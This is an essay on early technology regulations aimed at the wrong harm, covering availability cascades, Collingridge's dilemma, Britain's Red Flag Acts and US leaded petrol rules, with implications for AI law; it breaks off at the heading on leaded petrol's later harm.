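# Early technology rules written around the wrong failure mode, and what they suggest for AI law

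## What it means for a rule to address the wrong failure mode

Governments often write rules for a new technology before they have much experience of it in ordinary use. They did so for steam engines on public roads, nuclear reactors, genetic engineering and the internet, and they are now doing so for artificial intelligence (AI). This means they have to guess which dangers will matter most. Sometimes they guess wrong, and the rule deals with the danger that was most discussed when it passed, while a different danger does more damage.

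A failure mode is a particular way in which a technology, or people's use of it, leads to harm. For example, a car's brakes can fail, its driver can fall asleep, or its exhaust can damage the lungs of people who live beside the road. The first rule for a technology is the earliest law, regulation or official guideline that deals specifically with it. A salient harm is one that is vivid and widely discussed when the drafters write that rule, whatever the harm's size. Sunstein (2005) similarly writes in *Precautions against What?* that some risks stand out "whatever their actual magnitude". A later harm is one that the first rule did not address and that proved larger or more lasting than the salient harm. It may have begun at the same time as the salient harm, but people recognized how much it mattered only later.

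Suppose two parents give their ten-year-old a first phone. They have just read a news story about a stranger who befriended children online, so they set one rule, a limit of twenty contacts. Six months later no stranger has written, but the child is messaging those twenty friends until one in the morning and falling asleep at school. The stranger was the salient harm, and the lost sleep is the later harm. The number of contacts is a proxy, something easy to measure that the rule uses in place of the danger itself. Parents can count contacts in seconds but have no quick way to measure how risky each one is.

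The parents' rule could have failed in other ways. If strangers had been the real danger, the limit would have addressed the right harm but might have done little to prevent it, because one of the twenty contacts could be a stranger. A ban on taking the phone out of the house would have been too restrictive, since it would have removed most of the reason for having one. A rule made only after the stranger had written would have come too late.

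All of these faults occur in public regulation. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, the economist Timur Kuran and Sunstein (1999) cite American estimates of what rules cost per life saved, from $100,000 for rules on steering columns and space heaters to well over $10 million for rules on certain carcinogens, though they also point to a sceptical discussion of such data. The response to exhaust fumes came late. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, says that people put millions of dirty cars on the road before they started to clean them up.

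A rule addresses the wrong failure mode only if it targets the wrong harm. Legislators can strengthen a weak rule, trim an expensive one, or act sooner next time, but none of these remedies helps when the rule targets the wrong harm. Stricter enforcement of the twenty-contact limit would not have given the child an hour more sleep, and if the parents had acted earlier, they might have had even less idea of what to look for. Some well-known complaints about early technology laws therefore concern a different fault. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the legal scholar Dickinson (2026) argues for making fewer such laws, objecting that they entrench established firms and suppress experimentation, but a law could do both and still target the right harm.

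### Why drafters fix on a salient harm

Part of the explanation is psychological. People tend to judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of an example, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. It saves effort and often works, but it also produces predictable errors. Kuran and Sunstein report that people underestimate deaths from heart disease, strokes and asthma, which get little publicity, and grossly overestimate deaths from accidents and electrocution, which get a great deal. They also note that American drivers had about 500,000 collisions with deer in 1996, in which 100 people died, yet most Americans considered industrial waste dumps a much greater danger to themselves.

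People also find some risks harder to accept than others of the same size. Kuran and Sunstein list traits that make a risk less tolerable, including novelty, lack of personal control, a human source, a history of accidents and immediate effects. People more readily tolerate a familiar risk with delayed effects and victims nobody can identify. A new machine that kills a bystander in the street has nearly all the traits that make a risk hard to accept, while a harm that builds up slowly across a population has several that make it easier to accept. This is a problem for anyone drafting a first rule because, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the harms of innovation tend to be unanticipated, diffuse, delayed and collective.

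Kuran and Sunstein described how private misjudgements spread and reach a legislature, a process they named an availability cascade. Their main example is Love Canal, a disused waterway near Niagara Falls in New York State.

The Love Canal case began with a salient event in 1976, when the canal overflowed after several years of heavy rain and snow and the local press began to report that residents were afraid for their health. Between 1942 and 1953, the Hooker Chemical Company had filled the canal with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste, covered it with dirt and sold the site to the local school board for $1. A neighbourhood of more than 200 houses had since grown up around it.

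People also learn from one another. Kuran and Sunstein illustrate this with a row of imaginary neighbours. Ames gives the impression of believing that a waste dump is dangerous. Barr has serious doubts but sets them aside because Ames seems convinced. Cotton would have laughed at the idea, but begins to take it seriously after seeing two believers. Douglas sees three and accepts it without further thought, and Entin reasons that so many friends cannot all be wrong. Five people now believe the dump is dangerous, and their belief rests on at most one person's evidence. Economists call this an informational cascade. Following others is reasonable for someone who knows little, so none of the neighbours has behaved foolishly. A cascade requires that most people lack good information of their own and that they differ in how readily they follow others. If everyone were equally easy to persuade,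 they would all change their minds at once instead of one after another.

Concern for reputation strengthens the effect, because some people voice alarm or hide their doubts to win approval or avoid blame. At Love Canal, those who questioned the prevailing view risked being taken for accomplices in a cover-up. This reputational cascade feeds the informational one. Others cannot tell sincere believers from frightened sceptics, so they count both as evidence for the alarm and become less likely to doubt it themselves.

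Some people deliberately drive the process. Kuran and Sunstein call them availability entrepreneurs, and stress that many, perhaps most, believe what they say. At Love Canal the leading one was Lois Gibbs, a resident. She organised a petition, went door to door and later helped take two coffins to the state capitol to keep the story in the news. Politicians responded to the campaign in August 1978, when the state's health commissioner declared an emergency and the governor, in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families at public expense.

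By 1980, polls found that 80 per cent of Americans wanted prompt federal action on abandoned waste sites. In the last step of the cascade, Congress passed the Superfund statute, which called for $1.6 billion of spending over five years. Environmental Protection Agency officials had been drafting such a law before the publicity of 1978, but Kuran and Sunstein argue that the cascade was crucial to the statute's passage. They also report that the state health department's follow-up studies found no abnormal health trends among the residents. Congress had nonetheless allocated $13.6 billion to clean-up by 1994.

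Kuran and Sunstein argue that the spending outlasted the evidence because a cascade leaves behind a settled public opinion that individuals have little reason to challenge. Anyone who does so alone loses popularity and is unlikely to change the general view. Younger people, who never saw the original event, learn its lesson from everyone else.

The theory has two limits when applied to a particular law. First, a cascade can form around a grave danger as easily as around a trivial one. Kuran and Sunstein credit campaigners with breaking silences about real problems, and the same pressures can also keep a serious danger out of discussion. A wave of publicity before a statute therefore shows how one harm came to dominate the debate, but not whether that harm was small. Second, researchers cannot use the theory to predict which event will set off a cascade. Kuran and Sunstein concede that tiny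 accidents of timing can determine this, and that researchers cannot always identify those accidents even afterwards.

Dickinson offers another explanation, a recurring cycle of wonder, fear and legislation that runs from the printing press to ChatGPT. He draws on the sociologist Stanley Cohen's idea of a moral panic, in which the public treats a novelty such as the comic book or the video game as a vice. He also argues that organised interests can shape a rule to suit themselves. If he is right, drafters may sometimes target a particular harm because a powerful industry prefers that to the alternatives. In Kuran and Sunstein's account, the stronger lobby need not prevail, because the weaker side can win by setting off a cascade at the right moment. The two accounts are compatible, and only the record of a particular law can show which fits it better.

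### Collingridge's dilemma

Even a legislature free of such pressures would face a difficulty that David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change its course easily, but they don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they do, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

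In Collingridge's dilemma, ignorance comes first because a young technology is still changing, and many of its effects appear only when large numbers of people use it and arrange their lives around it. Resistance comes later because the widespread use that reveals the harm also creates firms, workers and customers with a stake in carrying on. Collingridge worked out the dilemma mainly from nuclear power, air and water pollution and the history of the car.

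Writers on AI now cite the dilemma routinely. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) sets it beside the "pacing problem", that legal institutions cannot keep up with technical change. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, presents it as a choice for governments between regulating too little and regulating too much. That version is handy, but it reduces the problem to how much governments regulate and leaves out which harms they regulate. A government can make both mistakes at once by being strict about one harm and ignoring another. Chesterman also mentions a more relevant saying, "Amara's law", which holds that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short term and underestimate them in the long term.

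*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that industrial democracies have controlled many technological risks rather well since the 1970s, which contradicts the dilemma's literal implication that good regulation is impossible. One reason is that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new factory process may be hard to understand, but chemists can still work out what will leave the chimney and where it will go. Control also tends to catch up eventually, though the article counts this as success only if nature can withstand the harm done in the meantime. Regulation is harder when the mechanism of harm is new, when the harm depends on how people and institutions respond, or when the technology is a broad and loosely defined capability. AI models that can do many different tasks fit the last description closely.

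Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless either. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that he wanted governance that adapts to new evidence. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers quote the dilemma far more often than they engage with his remedies, which fill much of his work. He recommended keeping several technical options open, preferring systems that tolerate mistakes, and making decisions that people can reverse if they turn out badly. He called this last quality corrigibility. It reduces the need for foresight, because a wrong first guess tends to do less damage when it is easier to undo.

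### Four questions for each case

Kuran and Sunstein's theory and Collingridge's dilemma imply different things about what the drafters of a misdirected rule knew. Under Collingridge's dilemma, evidence of the later harm did not yet exist, whereas in a cascade of the kind Kuran and Sunstein describe, the evidence may have existed while nobody able to act on it was paying attention. The historical record can often show which explanation fits, and four questions help identify it.

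1. Which harm did the drafters name? The text of the rule and the debates around it usually give the answer.
2. What did they know of the later harm? Perhaps nobody had identified it, or a few specialists had warned of it and gone unheard. Or the drafters knew of it and chose to leave it outside the rule, which is a scope exclusion and a different thing from an oversight.
3. How large did each harm prove? A salient harm that stayed small may have been minor all along, or may have stayed small because the rule worked.
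4. Could anyone change the rule, and did they? Some rules come with a revision procedure, a written process that sets out who may change the rule, when, and on what evidence. Others can change only if a legislature finds the time and the will to pass a new law.

Hindsight makes a later harm look more obvious than it was to drafters, who faced many possible harms, most of which never happened. A fair judgement of the drafters has to rest on what they could have read at the time. Even then, cases chosen because they fit the pattern can make it look more common than it is.

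## Britain's road locomotive laws and the arrival of the motor car

Between 1861 and 1898 the British Parliament passed the Locomotive Acts, a series of laws on self-propelled road vehicles. The most famous, the Locomotives Act 1865, or Red Flag Act, required someone carrying a red flag to walk in front of each vehicle. Commentators now use it as an example of bad technology law. *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, presents the flag as a precaution against the newly invented motor car and draws lessons from it for AI.

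Parliament passed the 1865 Act about twenty years before anyone built a practical petrol car. Legislators were thinking of the traction engine, a heavy steam-powered vehicle that pulled wagons or farm machinery.

### Two Acts for steam engines

By 1860 British farmers were using steam engines to plough and thresh. Contractors owned many of the engines and moved them by road from farm to farm. The *Locomotive Act 1861* let the engines travel at up to 10 miles an hour on open roads and 5 in towns and villages. It also required at least two people to be in charge of an engine, and normally limited engines to 12 tons in weight and 7 feet in width.

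The 1861 Act also let the Home Secretary restrict or ban any type of engine that damaged the roads or endangered the public, in one district or everywhere, and later change or withdraw the order. Sir George Grey, Home Secretary in 1865, described how this worked in a Commons debate recorded in Hansard. When residents complained and the local magistrates supported them, Grey asked the chief constable to check the facts. He never banned the engines outright, but in several districts he allowed them on the roads only at night, generally from ten or eleven until six or seven in the morning.

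For some owners the orders were nearly as bad as a ban. In a Lords debate recorded in Hansard, Lord Kinnaird, who had two engines and farms five miles apart, described how hard it was to get an engine into a field in the dark. The Earl of Hardwicke said the orders had almost stopped the use of a valuable machine.

Three MPs had by then brought in a bill, which Hansard lists as regulating locomotives "for agricultural and other purposes". It became the 1865 Act, known as the Red Flag Act, and replaced the Home Secretary's power with fixed rules. Each engine now needed a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with the flag, warn riders, help horses past and signal the driver to stop. The speed limit fell to 4 miles an hour on open roads and 2 in towns. In return, owners could use engines of up to 14 tons and 9 feet wide, and they were no longer subject to the Home Secretary's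 night-time orders, though town authorities could still set hours. The Act was stricter than its predecessor on speed and crew, but its sponsors meant it to help engine users.

### What members of Parliament feared

Horses came up more than anything else in the 1865 debates. They pulled almost all the other traffic, and a frightened horse could bolt with a carriage behind it. Members disagreed about how often engines frightened horses. Wykeham Martin had a certificate from the local authorities that engines had used the narrow streets of Rochester and Chatham for seven years without an accident. The Earl of Caithness had driven an engine 160 miles from Inverness to John o'Groats without frightening a single horse. Colonel Sykes thought the House was panicking, and said heaps of stones beside the road frightened horses more readily than engines did.

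However, Grey had told the Commons early in its debate that there had been fatal accidents. He gave no number, but he had chief constables' reports from several districts, which are better evidence than one careful driver's account of his own journey.

Members also worried about the size of the engines. One pointed out that a machine 9 feet wide could meet a cart in a lane only 12 feet wide. Others mentioned weak bridges and the cost of road repairs, which fell on local ratepayers. Acton Ayrton, a London MP, by contrast, thought slow engines would obstruct the capital's traffic, and that 10 miles an hour might be better there than 2.

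The details of the rule were mostly guesswork. Some members wanted the man on foot to walk 100 yards ahead, because a fast carriage in a narrow lane might otherwise reach the engine before anyone could stop. Others thought the driver would lose sight of him at that distance. The Commons voted 90 to 32 to put him "not more than" 60 yards ahead. The Earl of Carnarvon then objected in the Lords that this would let the man walk five yards in front, where he could prevent nothing, and the final Act says "not less than" 60 yards. Nobody mentioned a flag in either debate. Parliament probably added it when a Lords committee examined the bill afterwards.

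The flag requirement lasted thirteen years. According to Hansard, an MP called the flag useless in June 1877 and cited evidence given to a parliamentary committee that it frightened horses. The following year Parliament dropped the flag in England and reduced the distance a person had to walk ahead of the engine to 20 yards. The speed limits stayed, and local authorities gained the power to close their roads to engines for up to eight hours a day and to charge a licence fee of up to £10.

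### How the law came to cover the car

The 1861 and 1865 Acts both applied to locomotives "propelled by Steam or any other than Animal Power". In the 1860s this definition was a workable proxy for danger, since almost anything that moved along a road without an animal was a heavy steam engine. That changed when engineers in Germany and France began to build light petrol vehicles in the 1880s. According to Hansard, Lord Harris told the Lords in 1896 that the courts had held the definition to cover any vehicle not moved by a horse or by the rider's own legs. This meant that even someone on a motor tricycle needed three attendants.

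According to Hansard, George Shaw Lefevre, the minister responsible, told the Commons in June 1895 that the law had "practically prohibited" light cars, although Parliament had meant it mainly for engines that pulled loads. He added that a petrol car had just won a trial run from Paris to Bordeaux at 15 miles an hour, and that such cars bothered horses no more than ordinary traffic did.

That summer Evelyn Ellis, an early motorist, drove a petrol car 56 miles from Micheldever to Datchet in five and a half hours. Hansard records an MP describing the journey to the Commons. Ellis averaged about 10 miles an hour, two and a half times the legal maximum. Under the 1861 limits, most of the journey would have been close to legal. The obstacle was Parliament's decision in 1865 to replace a moderate limit, backed by orders against particular engines, with one strict limit for everything, rather than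 the flag requirement, which had gone by then.

Shaw Lefevre's bill lapsed when the government fell, and his successor, Henry Chaplin, took up another in 1896. Chaplin told MPs that someone still had to walk ahead waving a red flag, as Hansard records, and Harris told the Lords much the same. Parliament had removed the flag requirement in England eighteen years earlier, but some councils had kept it in their byelaws, which may explain the ministers' mistake. UK Parliament's online history *Look out in the blackout* still states that a pedestrian with a flag walked ahead of cars until 1896.

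### From exemption to the driving test

The *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* exempted vehicles under three tons from the older rules, provided they gave off no smoke or visible vapour. It set a speed limit of 14 miles an hour and let the Local Government Board, a government department, choose a lower one. The Board chose 12 miles an hour. Harris admitted that the government was "legislating somewhat in the dark", because Britain had almost no experience of such vehicles.

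Much of the 1896 debate was about damage to country roads and who would pay for it. One Irish member feared for horse breeding. Members also discussed the danger of speed, and several wanted a limit of 10 miles an hour. H. C. F. Luttrell, who proposed a limit of 14, pointed out in a debate reported in Hansard that policemen judged furious driving partly by how hard the horse was working, which would not help them with a car. A. J. Mundella wanted rules on speed and wheels that officials could change as the invention developed. The condition about vapour covered only visible emissions, so it offered no protection when refiners later added lead to petrol.

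The Motor Car Act 1903 raised the speed limit to 20 miles an hour and introduced number plates and driving licences, though applicants for a licence did not have to show that they could drive. Britain had about 145,000 motor vehicles in 1910 and almost 2.3 million in 1930, according to Hansard (1939). By then many drivers ignored the limit. Herbert Morrison, the transport minister, argued in 1930 that probably no member of the Commons obeyed it, and that legislators therefore had no right to enforce it. The Road Traffic Act of that year abolished the limit for cars and required drivers to insure themselves against injuring other people.

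National figures for road deaths begin in 1926, when 4,886 people died. The total rose by half in four years.

| Year | People killed on the roads in Great Britain |
|---|---|
| 1928 | 6,138 |
| 1929 | 6,696 |
| 1930 | 7,305 |
| 1931 | 6,691 |
| 1932 | 6,667 |
| 1933 | 7,125 |
| 1934 | 7,323 |

The numbers up to 1933 come from a Home Office answer in Hansard. The 1934 total is the sum of the separate counts for pedestrians, cyclists and other road users in Hansard (1935), which also gives a slightly higher figure for 1933, 7,188. Almost half the people killed in 1934 were pedestrians. In 1931, motor vehicles, trams and trolleybuses killed 5,936 people, while 339 people, excluding trespassers and suicides, died on the railways (Hansard, 1932).

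Parliament changed course in the Road Traffic Act 1934, which imposed a limit of 30 miles an hour in built-up areas and introduced a driving test, compulsory for new drivers from June 1935. Road deaths fell by 822 in 1935, according to *Reduction in Britain*, a news agency report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, which implies a total of about 6,500. The report calls this the first fall since the invention of the car, but the official figures also show falls in 1931 and 1932.

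According to another report in Papers Past (1936), Leslie Hore-Belisha, the transport minister, suggested that the 1935 figures conclusively proved the value of controlling speed. They are weaker evidence than he suggested, because the driving test began in the same year and deaths had also fallen by 614 in 1931, the first year in which cars had no speed limit. Still, the number of vehicles was growing by about 450 a day in 1935, so a fall in deaths as large as that year's probably reflected some improvement in safety.

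### How well the red flag story holds up

In the popular account, the Acts crippled the British car industry. Chaplin told the Commons in 1896 that Britain was "greatly behind" other countries and that foreigners held the chief patents. Mundella said that too much legislation had already held the country back in electricity and the telephone. Both men were arguing for a change in the law, and neither offered figures.

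The dates also limit how much the Acts can explain. The Acts could have deterred makers of petrol cars for only about ten years, from the mid-1880s to 1896. They must have hurt sales at home in those years, since few people would pay for a car they could not legally drive faster than a brisk walk. They had longer to discourage light steam carriages. Worcester People and Places' *The Horseless Carriage* (2023), a local history, says that British engineers lost ground after 1865 and attributes this to landowners in Parliament who preferred horses. But it also cites successful railways and cheap coal, which would have held back motor vehicles under any law. The Acts very likely delayed motoring in Britain, but it is much less clear whether they were the main reason France and Germany led the industry.

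The parliamentary debates give little support to the claim that railway companies and the horse trade were behind the 1865 rules. Members openly defended the farming interest, which wanted more engines on the roads. Nobody in the main 1865 debates spoke for the railways, although companies could have lobbied in private. People with a stake in horses did have defenders in 1896, when one MP asked the House to think of London's cabmen, but they failed to stop the bill. The case fits Dickinson's argument that organised interests shape technology laws, though unexpectedly the best-documented interest supported the new machine.

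The fears of 1865 were reasonable. A 14-ton engine could block a lane, strain a bridge or frighten a horse, and people had already died. Parliament kept restricting these engines after it freed light cars from the locomotive rules. The 1865 speed limits still applied to them in 1916, according to Commercial Motor's *The Law of Locomotives*.

Mass death on the roads was the larger harm, but it came later and nobody in 1865 could have foreseen it. The 1865 Act did account for collisions, and a car moving at 4 miles an hour behind a person on foot would have killed very few people. The rule was defensible for road locomotives, but a broad definition extended it to the very different motor car, for which it was too restrictive in the 1890s. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a note in the Washington University Law Review, similarly places the Red Flag Acts among laws that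 caused unintended harm, and puts American steamboat laws in a separate group that failed to prevent harm.

The laws that followed come closer to targeting the wrong harm. In 1896 members of Parliament spent much of their time discussing road wear, and for more than thirty years after 1903 the state licensed drivers without testing them. But these laws fit the pattern only partly, because Parliament did see speed as a danger in 1896, though it did not foresee how many cars there would be.

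This weakens the red flag as an argument against early AI rules in general. AEI's post argues that regulators based their precautions on experience with horses, and that the flag gave the public a false sense of security. But the members who debated the 1865 bill had seen steam engines on the roads for years, and the post offers no evidence that anyone felt safer than they should have. The case supports a narrower warning about definitions. Parliament defined a class of vehicles by what powered them, and when a lighter and safer kind arrived, its makers had to wait about ten years for a new Act.

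## Leaded petrol in the United States

The American officials who wrote the first national rules for leaded petrol, in 1926, had far more warning of the later harm than Parliament had when it passed the Red Flag Act. Seven medical and scientific experts had studied the fuel for the Surgeon General, the head of the federal Public Health Service, and found no good reason to ban it. But they warned in *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926) that if the fuel came into wide use, even slight storage of lead in the body might cause poisoning or "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". The rules that followed dealt mainly with a different danger, to the people who made and mixed the concentrated additive.

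### How lead came into petrol

A petrol engine gets more work from its fuel if it squeezes the mixture of petrol and air harder before lighting it. In the engines of the time, however, this caused knock, the sound of fuel burning far too fast, which alarmed drivers and could damage the engine. Charles Kettering, head of research at General Motors, looked for a chemical that would stop it. According to his account in the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), adding 3 per cent iodine or 2 per cent aniline to the petrol worked, but the company could not get enough of either.

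*Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005) reports that Kettering's laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, found in December 1921 that tetraethyl lead, an oily liquid, stopped engine knock. About a thirteenth of 1 per cent was enough, and it cost roughly a penny a gallon. At first the burnt lead fouled the spark plugs. Kettering's chemists solved this by adding a bromine compound that combined with the lead and carried it out with the exhaust, so the finished product was designed to release lead into the street.

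The fuel went on sale in February 1923 under the name Ethyl. Needleman (1998) notes in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* that the label did not include the word "lead". In 1924, General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to market the fuel. The chemical company DuPont manufactured much of the additive.

In October 1922, according to *A 'Gift of God'* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985), the government chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets, and called the fuel "a serious menace to the public health". A senior official decided against a study, partly because it might take a year, and suggested relying on the industry's data. The Surgeon General then asked DuPont whether anyone had looked into the matter. Thomas Midgley, who ran the General Motors work on the additive, replied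 that nobody had done experiments, but that the average street would probably contain too little lead to detect.

General Motors then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to test the exhaust on animals. By late summer 1924, the contract required the Bureau to submit its papers to the Ethyl company for "comment, criticism, and approval" before publishing them.

### Deaths in the plants

The workers who made the additive were the first to suffer. Undiluted tetraethyl lead passes through the skin and gives off a poisonous vapour, and according to Kovarik, workers in the early plants had to open the reaction vessels between stages of the process. In late October 1924, five of the 49 workers at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey died within days, and 35 more had tremors, hallucinations or other severe symptoms. Some had to be put in straitjackets. Workers called the additive "looney gas" and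 DuPont's plant at Deepwater, New Jersey, the "House of the Butterflies", because poisoned men there snatched at imaginary insects.

Counts of the dead at the Bayway, Deepwater and Dayton plants range from 11 to 19. Rosner and Markowitz's figures for each plant add up to at least 11, the number Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a labour group, gave in 1925. Needleman puts the known deaths at 13 to 15. Kovarik counted at least 17 in *The Ethyl conflict & the media* (1994), and the figures for each plant in his 2005 article add up to 19.

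Most of the disagreement concerns Deepwater, where estimates range from four deaths to ten. A local editor told the New York Times that DuPont suppressed news about the plant, and the newspaper found it almost impossible to learn anything from the hospital that treated the workers. Kovarik had access to an internal DuPont report. Diagnosis was also difficult because the early symptoms differed from those of ordinary lead poisoning.

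The Bayway deaths were front-page news, and New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the fuel. The Bureau of Mines released its findings the day after the fifth man died, and called the danger of lead building up in the streets "seemingly remote". Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading expert on industrial disease, objected that the Bureau had kept its test animals' cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust collect. On 5 May 1925 the Ethyl company suspended sales.

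### The conference of 20 May 1925

The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, invited companies, scientists, health officials and trade unions to Washington to discuss the fuel. He began by telling them that no federal law let him control its sale, even if it proved harmful. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist and authority on poisonous gases, said the government would have full power to act if petrol were a food.

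Henderson had helped stir up the public alarm. In October 1924 he told newspapers that one faulty car on Fifth Avenue could cause mania among people nearby, because he thought motorists would carry the additive undiluted. He corrected himself within days. By the conference he was warning about a slower danger. The transcript of his speech there shows how he estimated it.

Henderson had already measured carbon monoxide in New York's streets at about 1 part in 10,000. He calculated from the make-up of exhaust gas that an engine burning leaded petrol would give off about 1 milligram of lead with every 0.8 litres of carbon monoxide. A person in heavy traffic breathes 4,000 to 5,000 litres of air in ten hours, so they would take in about half a milligram of lead. Henderson cited an estimate that 1 milligram a day would almost certainly cause distinct poisoning.

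The calculation was rough, and assumed that nearly all the lead left the exhaust pipe and that leaded petrol was in general use. But Henderson's main point did not depend on the exact figure. He explained that the body stores lead, so a painter or printer might already carry as much as he could tolerate, and a little more from the street could make him ill. Joseph Aub, a Harvard doctor who studied lead poisoning, estimated that if all American petrol contained the additive, cars would spread 50,000 tons of lead across the country every year. Hamilton agreed that a company might control conditions inside a factory, but asked, "how are you going to control the whole country?"

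The companies replied that nobody had shown any harm to the public. Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati scientist whom General Motors had hired after deaths at its Dayton plant, promised that sales would stop at once if anyone proved an actual hazard, but said the industry would not give up the fuel because of opinions. Frank Howard, speaking for the Ethyl company, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that might make a gallon of petrol go 50 per cent further, and Burnham replied that it had been no gift of God to the 11 men it killed.

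Both sides wanted more research, but they disagreed about what should happen in the meantime. The critics wanted the companies to prove the fuel safe before selling it, while the companies wanted to keep selling it unless their critics could prove it harmful. The fuel had been on sale for only two years, so there could be no evidence yet about the effects of long-term, low exposure to it. This is the situation Collingridge described, except that doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous.

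The conference endorsed the pause in sales and asked Cumming to appoint a committee of seven experts to report by 1 January 1926 if possible. At Burnham's urging, the final resolution required public money to pay for the whole investigation.

### The study of 252 men

The deadline left no time to follow people from their first exposure, so James Leake, the Public Health Service surgeon in charge, went to Dayton and Cincinnati, where some drivers and garages had used leaded petrol since 1923. His team examined five groups of men, and the U.S. Public Health Service (1926) published the details in the same bulletin as the committee's report.

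| Men examined | Number | Exposure to lead |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers for the city of Dayton | 36 | Ordinary petrol |
| Drivers for a Dayton power company | 77 | Leaded petrol |
| Garage and filling-station workers | 21 | Ordinary petrol |
| Garage and filling-station workers | 57 | Leaded petrol |
| Workers at two industrial plants | 61 | Heavy lead dust |

Doctors examined the men in October and early November 1925. Besides a general medical check, they measured lead in the men's faeces and the strength of their forearms, which lead poisoning can weaken. They also looked for stippled red blood cells, whose small dots can be a sign that the body has absorbed lead. Each man received a random number, and only the doctor who took his work history knew which group he belonged to. The industrial workers were included to check that the tests could detect lead.

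The two groups of drivers had almost identical results, with definite stippling in 12 per cent of each. Garage workers who handled leaded petrol had absorbed somewhat more lead than the others. About 15 per cent of them excreted at least 0.3 milligrams of lead per gram of ash, compared with over 80 per cent of the industrial workers. None of the drivers or garage workers had clear symptoms of lead poisoning.

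The study was careful for its time, but it could not settle Henderson's question. It examined only grown men and no children, and the typical exposure was about two years. Leaded petrol had never made up more than 5 per cent of sales in either city, and the two groups of drivers shared the same streets. Comparing them could show what a man absorbed from his own car, but not what everyone would absorb once most cars used the fuel.

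Howell's committee reported on 17 January 1926 that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided that proper regulations controlled it. The committee listed the weaknesses of its evidence, including the small number of men studied and their short exposure, and said that widespread use might create very different conditions. It urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue the work, which "must not be allowed to lapse".

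### What the regulations covered

The Public Health Service had no power to impose regulations, so it drew up model ones and offered them to the states. The strictest part covered factories that made the additive. A factory had to check each worker's blood for stippling every week for the first three weeks, then every two months, and remove anyone whose results changed sharply. It also had to ventilate the machinery separately from the workrooms, inspect joints and valves daily, and label every container with its contents and the danger. The manufacturer had to add a dye to discourage people from using leaded petrol for cleaning.

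A second set of rules moved mixing from the filling station to large distribution centres, where trained workers would do it. Filling stations had to put up a sign telling customers to use the fuel only in engines. The last set required ventilation in garages, but the Public Health Service explained that this was mainly to protect against carbon monoxide.

These were sensible measures against the poisonings of 1923 to 1925, and they seem to have worked. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Report Surgeon General's Ad Hoc Committee on Tetraethyl Lead* (1959) states that officials knew of no clinical lead poisoning from making, mixing or using the additive since 1926, apart from deaths and illness among people who cleaned storage tanks. The companies supplied much of this information, but a federal official also visited three plants in 1958 and found very high standards.

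The regulations gave people on the street much less protection. The only rule that limited what came out of an exhaust pipe capped the additive at 1 part to 1,260 parts of petrol, about 3 cubic centimetres a gallon. This was a weak proxy because it limited the lead in each gallon but not the number of gallons. According to the 1959 report, the figure came from the industry's existing practice and had no basis in health research.

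The required monitoring had the same gap. The distributor had to choose at least 40 men who mixed the additive, test them regularly and send the results to the Surgeon General. The rules required no similar testing of drivers, city residents or children. The committee had left the long-term danger to future research, so this gap is a scope exclusion.

An early draft, *Regulations Proposed Following the Tetra-ethyl Lead Investigation*, stated that further research was under way to see whether the rules needed changing. The published version left that sentence out. It kept a remark that changes "may be advisable from time to time", but named nobody to make them and set no date for a review.

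### Who studied the fuel afterwards

No state ever adopted the regulations. The president of the Ethyl company promised to follow them voluntarily, and the Public Health Service later concluded that this had apparently removed the pressure for state laws. Sales resumed in 1926. The public investigation that Howell's committee had wanted did not continue.

Research continued, but Needleman writes that companies provided virtually all the money for lead research over the next 50 years, and that most of it went to Kehoe, who directed a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati and was also the Ethyl company's medical director. Needleman was a leading opponent of the industry, but Kehoe also acknowledged its funding. Kehoe, Thamann and Cholak (1933) state in *An Appraisal of the Lead Hazards Associated with the Distribution and Use of Gasoline* that the Ethyl company paid for their work.

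That study, based on examinations in 1929, shows what kind of question the money supported. The team examined 56 filling-station attendants, 50 tank-truck workers and 201 garage mechanics, choosing men with the greatest exposure. They reported that more than ten years of use had produced no substantiated case of lead poisoning from the finished fuel. The apparent conclusion that less exposed people were also safe holds only if everyone is equally sensitive to lead, and it treats poisoning as either present or absent.

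Kehoe also found lead in people who had never worked with it, including villagers in Mexico, and concluded that it was a natural part of the human body. However, the villagers ate from pottery that contained lead. His comparison groups had also been affected by modern exposure, so they could not show how much lead a body would contain without it.

American consumption of the lead additive rose from 700,000 pounds in 1924 to 510 million pounds in 1956. In 1958 the Ethyl company asked the Surgeon General about raising the limit from 3 to 4 cubic centimetres a gallon, and he appointed a new committee. Its members called it "regrettable" that nobody had carried out the investigations recommended in 1926, and wrote that measurements going back to that year would have allowed them to make a more objective decision. They still accepted the increase, because the available data did not show that it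 would significantly raise the danger to the public.

Publicly funded research might not have revealed the harm quickly. A larger study of healthy working men could still have found nothing, and few American laboratories in the 1920s could measure small amounts of lead reliably. But regular blood tests of ordinary city residents would at least have shown whether lead levels were rising as the fuel spread.

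### The later harm

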